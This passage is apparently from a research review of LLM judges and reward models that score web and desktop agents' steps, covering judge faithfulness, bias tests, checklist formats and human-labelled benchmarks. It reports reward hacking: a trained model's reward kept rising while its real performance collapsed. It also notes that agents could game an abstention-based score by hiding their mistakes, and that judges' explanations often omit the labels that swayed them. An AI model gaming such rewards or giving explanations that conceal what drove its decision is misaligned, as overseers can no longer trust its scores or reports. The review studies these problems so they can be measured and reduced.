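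WebArbiter generated the right criterion but did not check it properly. It seems to have relied on the agent's description instead of looking up the number in the page listing. This is a little surprising, because Peng and colleagues found that some wrong actions in WebArbiter's training data refer to elements that don't exist, which should have taught it to check numbers. Perhaps 6780 belongs to another element on the page, in which case a judge that had learned only to check whether a number exists would accept it. A short program that looks up the element's label and shows it to the judge would be more reliable than another written principle.

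### Web-Shepherd's three most common errors

Kim and colleagues examined 30 successful and 30 failed searches and identified Web-Shepherd's three most frequent errors, though they don't give counts:

- It misjudges what an action will do. For example, it gave a low score to a scroll that would have revealed the needed information at the next step.
- It misreads the current page, often because it overlooks what earlier actions changed. The agent then repeats actions unnecessarily.
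- It invents checklist items for features that the site lacks, such as search filters.

Only the third error is specific to checklists. WebArbiter's preference for hovering is an example of the first, and its acceptance of element 6780 is a misreading of the page. But a checklist can make the first error worse, because scrolling rarely completes an item and so gets little credit even when it is the right action.

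An invented checklist item sometimes changes the judge's choice. Suppose the item calls for filtering on a site that has no filters. If no action earns credit for it, the ranking stays the same. But if one action looks like an attempt to find the filters, it can earn an "In Progress" that a more useful action doesn't get, and the judge may choose the less useful action.

Better checklists would remove only some of Web-Shepherd's errors. On the Mind2Web steps of its own benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter judge makes about 30% fewer mistakes when it uses the reference checklists instead of its own. Kim and colleagues likewise conclude that the model's ability limits its accuracy, however good the checklist is.

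### Do the stated reasons cause the verdict?

Zhang and colleagues claim that narrative judges rationalise their choices, based on one such judge's low accuracy on unfamiliar sites. But a judge whose reasons determined its verdicts would also score badly if those reasons were wrong. A direct test would change the reasons, the criteria or an irrelevant detail and check whether the verdict changes. Researchers have run such tests on judges of text, but not on these judges of web actions.

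Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, attached false labels to pairs of answers and pairs of stories. For example, they might label one story as dating from 1950 and the other as dating from 2025. They then swapped the labels without changing the texts. In the table, "shift" is the percentage-point change in how often the judge picked the first story after the swap. "Mentioned" is the percentage of explanations that referred to the label. Each result comes from 100 pairs of stories.

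| Judge | Date: shift | Date: mentioned | Author's education: shift | Author's education: mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0 | 8 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1 | 19 | 3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 31 | 0 | 35 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 | 5 | 74 | 13 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0 | 65 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | 14 | 0 | 46 | 5.5 |

The labels often changed the verdict, and the explanations rarely mentioned them. However, the prompt required the verdict before the explanation, so the explanation could not have affected the verdict. Zhang and colleagues' narrative judge writes its explanation first, so it could influence the result. The models in the label test are also old by late-2026 standards.

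Counting mentions is also an imperfect measure of a cue's influence. On factual questions, Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's supposed ethnicity in 46% of its explanations, but swapping the labels moved its choices by only 3 points. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) similarly distinguishes mention from influence in newer judges such as GPT-5.5, which can mention citations in an explanation and still declare a tie. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can also be faithful without mentioning a hint. In its tests, human annotators agreed only 36% of the time when one checking model flagged an explanation as relying on a hint, which shows how hard such reliance is to detect automatically.

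### Reversing the criterion

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge responds to its criteria. The judge was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model from which WebArbiter-7B was trained, and it marked health answers against one criterion at a time. The first experiment kept the criterion fixed and paired an answer written to meet it with one written to violate it. Over 493 pairs, the judge passed 59% of the answers written to meet the criterion and 40% of those written to violate it, and it got both verdicts right in only 37.7% of pairs.

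In the second experiment, the researchers kept the answer fixed and reversed the criterion. The verdict changed in 16.8% of cases for answers from one model and 32.2% for answers from another. These low rates overstate the judge's errors, because it usually marked both versions as violated, which can be correct. An answer that never mentions antibiotics fails both "recommends antibiotics" and "advises against antibiotics". The first experiment is better evidence, although it depends on whether a small model wrote suitable answers, which the researchers checked by hand. It suggests that WebArbiter's base model was poor at applying even a single criterion, so any skill WebArbiter has at applying criteria must come largely from its training.

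Criteria can also be redundant. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that once judges had the official answer to a question, removing the detailed criteria made no measurable difference to their grading. A judge of agent steps usually has no official answer, so this finding may not apply there.

Another check is whether a judge's overall verdict follows from its own scores on separate criteria. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) fits formulas that predict the verdict from those scores and reports $R^2$, the share of the variation in verdicts that the best formula explains. $R^2$ ranges from 0.10 for DeepSeek-R1-32B to 0.74 for GPT-4o-mini. A low value means the stated criteria account for little of the verdict, but a high value doesn't prove that they caused it, because a judge's initial leaning towards a verdict can also influence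 its scores.

### Writing down the evidence first

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) compared three ways of judging summaries, using five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The free-form judge gave a verdict and a short explanation. The second judge used four criteria: accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. The third had to write notes on each criterion, with quotations, before scoring, and then base its verdict on those notes without editing them.

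In most tests the two summaries were paraphrases with the same content, so neither should have won. The researchers gave the summaries false authorship labels, then revealed the true ones. In separate tests, they padded one summary with redundant text or made its tone more confident. The ranges in the table cover the five models.

| Test | Free-form | Four criteria | Locked notes |
|---|---|---|---|
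| Verdict changed after the true labels appeared | 76–85% | 76–82% | 5–22% |
| Shift towards the padded summary, in points | 4–11 | 9–14 | 0–2 |
| Shift towards the confident summary, in points | 4–11 | 8–14 | 0–2 |

Criteria alone did not protect the judge and made it somewhat easier to sway with padding or a confident tone. Tapwal and colleagues think a criterion such as fluency lets the judge justify rewarding confident writing. But their printed prompt for the judge with criteria asks for the verdict before the explanation, so the result is a weak test of a judge like WebArbiter, which writes its analysis first.

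The locked judge is stable partly because it can't revise its notes when the labels change. That does not explain its resistance to padding, since its notes were written after it had seen the padded text. Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals, but the differences are large and appear in all five models. These results suggest that written reasons can constrain a verdict if the judge has to collect evidence first and then stick to it. WebArbiter would have been more likely to notice the mistake if it had been required to quote the page listing for element 6780.

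### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) measured how often a judge picks the better response but misses the reason it is better. Gemini 3 Pro wrote reference explanations and checked whether each judge's reasoning matched them. A mismatch means that a correct verdict is poor evidence of sound reasoning, though it doesn't prove that the judge invented its reasons afterwards.

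The free-form judge from *Reward Reasoning Model* was right 74.7% of the time on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences between responses, but 59.0% of its correct verdicts had mismatched reasons. Two versions of RM-R1, a judge that writes rubrics, were about as accurate and had mismatch rates of 50.7% and 32.9%. The rubrics may help, but the mismatch rates of the two RM-R1 versions differ by 17.8 percentage points, more than the 8.3 points between the worse version and the free-form judge.

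Rewarding only the verdict, as in WebArbiter's second training stage, raised the mismatch rate of a 14-billion-parameter judge from 40.0% to 46.9%, while a reward that also required matching reasons lowered it to 29.2%. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also reports that training on verdicts alone made a judge's reasons less like those of human experts.

Wang and colleagues give an example similar to WebArbiter's mistake with the element number. A user asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters. OpenAI's o3-mini preferred the correct response partly because its heading stated that the ads were under 100 characters. o3-mini did not check their length. The stronger o3 reached the same verdict by checking the limit. It also found three of the four reasons that human experts had given, while o3-mini found none.

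Bad reasons may matter more when a judge's verdicts are used as a training reward. Lai and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with two judges of nearly equal accuracy. With Qwen3-14B as the judge, the model kept improving. With the free-form judge, which gave many more mismatched reasons, the model's reward kept rising while its performance on other tests collapsed. The two judges differ in other ways, so this comparison can't establish that the reasons caused the difference.

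## Human labels of progress and how well judges match them

Most tests of web judges count the action from a successful run as correct and the sampled alternatives as wrong. This avoids having people assess each step, but it tests whether a judge prefers the demonstrated action, which isn't quite the same as tracking progress. In a few newer benchmarks, people label each step, and one benchmark measures progress from the website itself.

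### When another route also works

Suppose an agent has to find running shoes under $100, and the demonstrator opened the "Shoes" category and set a price filter. Typing "running shoes" into the search box is an equally good first step. If that action stays in the data labeled as wrong, a judge that prefers it loses a point in evaluation, and a judge trained on the data learns to reject it.

Kim and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both use rules to remove such alternatives. These rules can catch simple differences in form, but they are less likely to catch two different menus that lead to the same page, because that requires knowledge of the site. In the sample that Peng and colleagues checked, 30% of WebArbiter's "wrong" actions were valid.

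Valid alternatives in a test would limit even a perfect judge. Suppose each of the four rejected actions has a probability $p$ of being as good as the correct one, and the judge picks at random between equally good actions. Its best-of-N accuracy would be

$$\left(1 - \frac{p}{2}\right)^4,$$

which is 90% for $p = 0.05$ and only 52% for $p = 0.30$. The 8-billion-parameter WebArbiter scores 94% on the Mind2Web steps of WebPRMBench. So either no more than about 3% of the rejected actions there are equally good, or the judge has learned to recognise the demonstrators' habits. Stricter filtering lowers $p$ but leaves fewer close decisions in the test.

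### Labels for the effect of each step

For AgentProcessBench, Fan and colleagues had experts label each step by what it contributed, so a step can earn +1 whichever route the agent takes. Five models of very different ability attempted each of the benchmark's 200 tasks. Two experts labelled every run independently and agreed on 89.1% of steps, with a Cohen's κ of 0.767 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). They then settled their disagreements by discussion.

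The experts had help, including official solutions and labels from three language models. Their final labels match those models on only 66.9% to 72.1% of steps, so they did not simply copy them. A second group relabelled 100 runs without seeing the models' labels and matched the original labels on 84.06% of steps. The five-point drop could mean that the models' labels influenced the experts somewhat, though a new group might disagree a little more anyway.

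Fan and colleagues tested 20 judges, counting versions with and without extended reasoning separately. The table gives results as percentages across all four sets of tasks combined. A judge is counted as locating the first error if its first −1 is on the same step as the experts', or if neither the judge nor the experts find an error.

| Judge | Steps labelled correctly | First error located |
|---|---|---|
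| Gemini 3 Flash, extended reasoning | 81.6 | 65.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.3 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.2, extended reasoning | 71.0 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, extended reasoning | 68.5 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, extended reasoning | 63.2 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.1 | 40.7 |

A judge that gave every step +1 would get about 63% of steps right, based on the published label shares and run lengths. Qwen3-8B with extended reasoning does about as well as this baseline. On the tool-calling tasks from BFCL, where about 77% of steps are correct, only two of the 20 judges clearly beat the baseline.

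Fan and colleagues examined the errors of two judges in detail, and both give +1 too often. The judges have the most trouble with neutral steps, because the value of an exploratory search may only become clear later. Judges also do worse on long runs. On the longest quarter of runs, accuracy in locating the first error falls by 11 to 22 points.

The prompt defines the three labels in general terms and adds rules, such as judging each step only by what the agent knew at the time. The judge reasons about every step in prose, then gives its labels at the end. This combines fixed principles with a free-form justification, without a task-specific checklist. Every judge gets the same prompt, so the benchmark results can't be used to compare formats.

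One experiment did vary a criterion, the rule that errors carry over to dependent steps. Fan and colleagues had judges choose the best of eight runs for each question in GAIA, a set of research tasks, with and without this rule. Removing it lowered the success rate from 64.2% to 50.9% with DeepSeek-V3.2 using extended reasoning, but raised it from 49.1% to 52.8% with the same model in its ordinary mode. The percentages are consistent with a set of 53 questions, which would mean changes from 34 to 27 successes and from 26 to 28. How much a single rule matters may depend on the judge, but the sample is too small to be sure.

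### Sub-goals on a desktop computer

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) labels progress in more detail. Its agents work on Linux desktops on tasks such as building a spreadsheet, summarising its data in a report and using its chart in a presentation. The benchmark has 305 tasks with 2,814 sub-goals and more than 67,000 human labels. A language model drafted the sub-goals and annotators corrected them. The researchers kept only tasks whose sub-goals must be completed in order.

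For each step, annotators recorded which sub-goal the agent was working on, whether that sub-goal was feasible, whether the step advanced it, and whether the step completed it. If the sub-goal is to add a slide, clicking "New Slide" advances and completes it once the slide appears. Progress requires an observable change, so rechecking finished work usually doesn't count. Annotators spent 5 to 20 hours on each task.

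The next table compares two OpenAI models, both at maximum reasoning effort, with a human reviewer who labelled the runs independently. The first four rows give macro-F1 in percent, which is the average of the F1 scores for "Yes" and "No", so a judge can't score well by always answering "Yes". Each label after the first counts only where the judge got the previous one right.

| What the judge has to decide | Human reviewer | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
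|---|---|---|---|
| Which sub-goal the step targets | 98.4 | 97.0 | 97.7 |
| Whether it is feasible | 91.6 | 61.9 | 58.9 |
| Whether the step advances it | 94.1 | 74.7 | 52.8 |
| Whether the step completes it | 97.6 | 94.3 | 93.3 |
| Share of sub-goals with the right final status | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.2 |
| Task score (100 minus the average error) | 96.0 | 93.0 | 89.6 |

The judges can tell when the agent has reached a milestone, but are much worse at telling which steps brought it closer. Luna, the cheapest of the three models tested, is barely better at judging progress than a coin toss, which would score at most 50. People also find progress slightly harder to judge than completion, with a κ of 0.869 for progress and 0.940 for completion.

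For checklist judges like Web-Shepherd, the ranking of actions often depends on which one earns an "In Progress" on the current item. This kind of decision is difficult for the OSWorld-Pro judges, even though they have access to the result of every action and Web-Shepherd doesn't.

Part of the gap may come from the prompt. The annotators had detailed rules for what counts as progress and feasibility, while the judge was asked only whether each sub-goal is "feasible, being progressed towards, and completed". More reasoning doesn't make up for the missing definitions. Sol's completion score rises from 67.8 without reasoning to 94.3 at maximum effort, but its progress score rises only from 69.5 to 74.7, and Luna's progress score falls slightly.

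The judge marks a checklist without general principles or a written explanation, though the judge models can reason internally before answering. Wang and colleagues tried dozens of prompts, starting with ones that asked a separate question for every step and sub-goal. They report accuracy only for the final version, which handles a whole run in one request, so OSWorld-Pro doesn't compare formats either.

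Two other sets of human labels are less suited to measuring progress. The benchmark in *SeekJudge* (2026) covers 278 computer tasks and marks each step as correct or incorrect. Only about 500 of its roughly 5,000 steps are errors, so a judge that approved everything would be about 90% accurate. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) labels whether each of 2,264 actions stays on task, but an action can stay on task without making progress. Its three annotators agreed closely (Fleiss' κ of 0.84), but another annotator had already removed uninformative steps, such as waiting or clicking on empty space. Many of the removed steps would have been the hardest to label for progress.

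### How certain people are

High agreement can hide doubt if annotators have no way to express it. In *From Table to Cell*, Kwok, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked people to label 360 steps taken by TABALIGN, a system that answers questions by sorting, filtering and reading tables. When asked whether a step was correct, the annotators could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure", and they chose "unsure" for 46.9% of the steps. Their reasons were that tool outputs were cut off, the purpose of a step was unclear, or a step had a syntax error but its approach might have been right.

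On the 190 steps where people were confident, GPT-5 agreed with them 73.2% of the time (κ = 0.48), even though its prompt included the correct final answer. Agreement ranged from 53.3% on one set of questions to 91.3% on another.

Kwok and colleagues compare this with a narrower question, whether a particular table cell is needed for the answer. GPT-5 agreed with people on 93.0% of cells (κ = 0.68). The comparison somewhat favours cells, because the labellers had no "unsure" option and most cells in a large table are plainly irrelevant. But narrow factual questions seem easier to label, much as completion is easier to label than progress in OSWorld-Pro.

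The annotators for AgentProcessBench and OSWorld-Pro had more help. Fan and colleagues gave them official solutions and a 0 label for debatable steps, while Wang and colleagues provided a screenshot of every step and rules for unclear cases. The annotators' high agreement shows that trained people can apply the same rules consistently, but different rules would produce different labels. If an agent reopens an invoice to check the total and finds no mistake, the OSWorld-Pro label would normally be no progress, but a developer of accounting software might want to reward that check.

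### A judge that can abstain

Qin, Yin and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, allow the judge to abstain when it can't tell whether an agent met a requirement. They score whole runs on SkillsBench, a set of 87 tool-using tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes a checklist for each task from the instruction and the official tests, before it has seen any run. GPT-5.4-mini then reads the log of a run and marks each item "Yes", "No" or "Abstain". Only tool outputs and file contents in the log count as evidence, so the agent can't earn a "Yes" by saying that it saved a file. The score is

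$$\frac{\text{number of Yes}}{\text{number of Yes} + \text{number of No}}.$$

A run with four "Yes" marks, one "No" and five abstentions scores 0.80, but it would score 0.40 if abstentions counted as failures. An agent that leaves little evidence of its mistakes can therefore score well, which would be a serious loophole in training. Qin and colleagues recommend against using the score as a reward without further study.

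They also tested whether the judge's marks depend on the evidence. For 218 items that the judge had marked "Yes", they replaced the decisive evidence with a plausible wrong value. The mark changed to "No" in 73.5% of cases and to "Abstain" in 4.6%, but stayed at "Yes" in about a fifth.

The study also compares several judging methods, all using the same judge model. In the table, AUC is the chance that a successful run scores higher than a failed one, with ties counting as half. The last two columns use 96 runs from 12 tasks. Five people rated and compared these runs without seeing the checklists.

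| Method | AUC | Agreement with people's choice of the better run | Correlation with people's progress ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist written from the instruction and official tests | 0.689 | 0.730 | 0.382 |
| One overall score from 0 to 10 | 0.619 | 0.613 | 0.218 |
| TICK (an earlier method for writing checklists) | 0.598 | 0.691 | 0.162 |
| The same five questions for every task | 0.613 | 0.569 | 0.132 |

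This comes closest to comparing formats against human judgments of progress, with the five general questions roughly standing in for principles. But the new checklist contains more information, since 82.3% of its items correspond to an official test. TICK, a checklist whose questions come from the instruction, separates successes from failures no better than a single overall score does. So the new checklist's advantage probably comes more from the content of its items than from the checklist format.

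The differences are also uncertain. On runs scored both ways, the new checklist's AUC is 0.056 higher than the overall score's, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.002 to 0.118. The confidence intervals for the two methods' correlations with human ratings overlap widely.

The people in the study often disagreed about progress, with a Krippendorff's α of 0.466. They gave successful runs an average of 8.86 out of 10 and failed runs 7.88, apparently because the logs often didn't show what had gone wrong. The judge had the same difficulty on SWE-bench Verified. It abstained on 42.1% of the items, which avoids guessing but doesn't help a developer choose between two runs. It gave the successful and failed runs the same score in 58 of 74 pairs.

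### Reading progress from the website

Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, get information about progress without a judge or annotators. Their benchmark, WebStep, has 1,800 tasks on ten websites that the researchers built. A program behind each site tracks the agent's current page, its filters and the facts it has seen. Every click goes to this program, which updates the state and redraws the page, so the benchmark records exactly what each action changed. Each task has one correct target, and many include decoys that look right until the agent opens their detail pages.

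The record shows where similar agents differ. UI-TARS completes 37.1% of the tasks and GUI-Owl 34.4%. UI-TARS finds the target more often (49.2% against 43.3%) but is less likely to finish the task after finding it (73.9% against 78.6%). Chung and colleagues also compare successful and failed runs of the same task to find the last state the runs shared. After that state, the failed run may take a wrong turn, miss its chance to finish or finish too early.

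Automatic measures still depend on how their terms are defined. An agent counts as having "found" the target only if the target was the last item it opened before its final action. If it opens the target, checks one more item and then picks the target from the results list, the measure records a failed search even though the task succeeded. Such cases are rare. For UI-TARS, multiplying the two rates gives 36.4%, so they make up less than one percent of its tasks.

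Researchers could also use WebStep to label individual steps. Because the program determines the result of every action, they could calculate how many actions remain on the shortest route before and after each step. An action would count as progress if it lowered that number. Two equally short routes would therefore get equal credit, which labels based on a single demonstration can't guarantee.

The agent doesn't know which item is the target. Opening a decoy may be a sensible way to rule it out, but it brings the agent no closer to the target's page. A good label would also have to credit new relevant facts, which WebStep records. The sites are simpler than real ones, with no live updates or personalised content, so a judge's results on them might not hold on real sites.

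### Which benchmark could compare the formats

AgentProcessBench would be the easiest benchmark to start with, because its runs contain only text and even small models can judge them. If two judges each got about 75% of the 8,509 steps right, the standard error of the difference between their accuracies would be about 0.7 percentage points, or somewhat more because steps from the same run are related. Researchers could write the benchmark's general rules as principles, turn them into checks for each task, or explain them in prose. They could also train the judges. When Fan and colleagues trained one on 800 of the runs, its accuracy on the other 200 rose from 55.3% to 74.6%. A new test should keep all five runs of a task together, in either the training set or the test set.

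OSWorld-Pro is better suited to testing how judges assess progress itself, because it separates advancing a sub-goal from completing it. Every judge would need the same sub-goals and the annotators' definitions, or the checklist judge would have an unfair advantage. A useful first experiment would add those definitions to the existing prompt and check whether the score for progress rises.

Neither benchmark includes the sets of alternative actions for a single step that Web-Shepherd and WebArbiter have to choose among. WebStep could supply them, because a researcher can return a site to the same state and try each action from there. That makes WebStep the best choice for comparing judges for reward-guided search, provided researchers first work out how to credit useful exploration.
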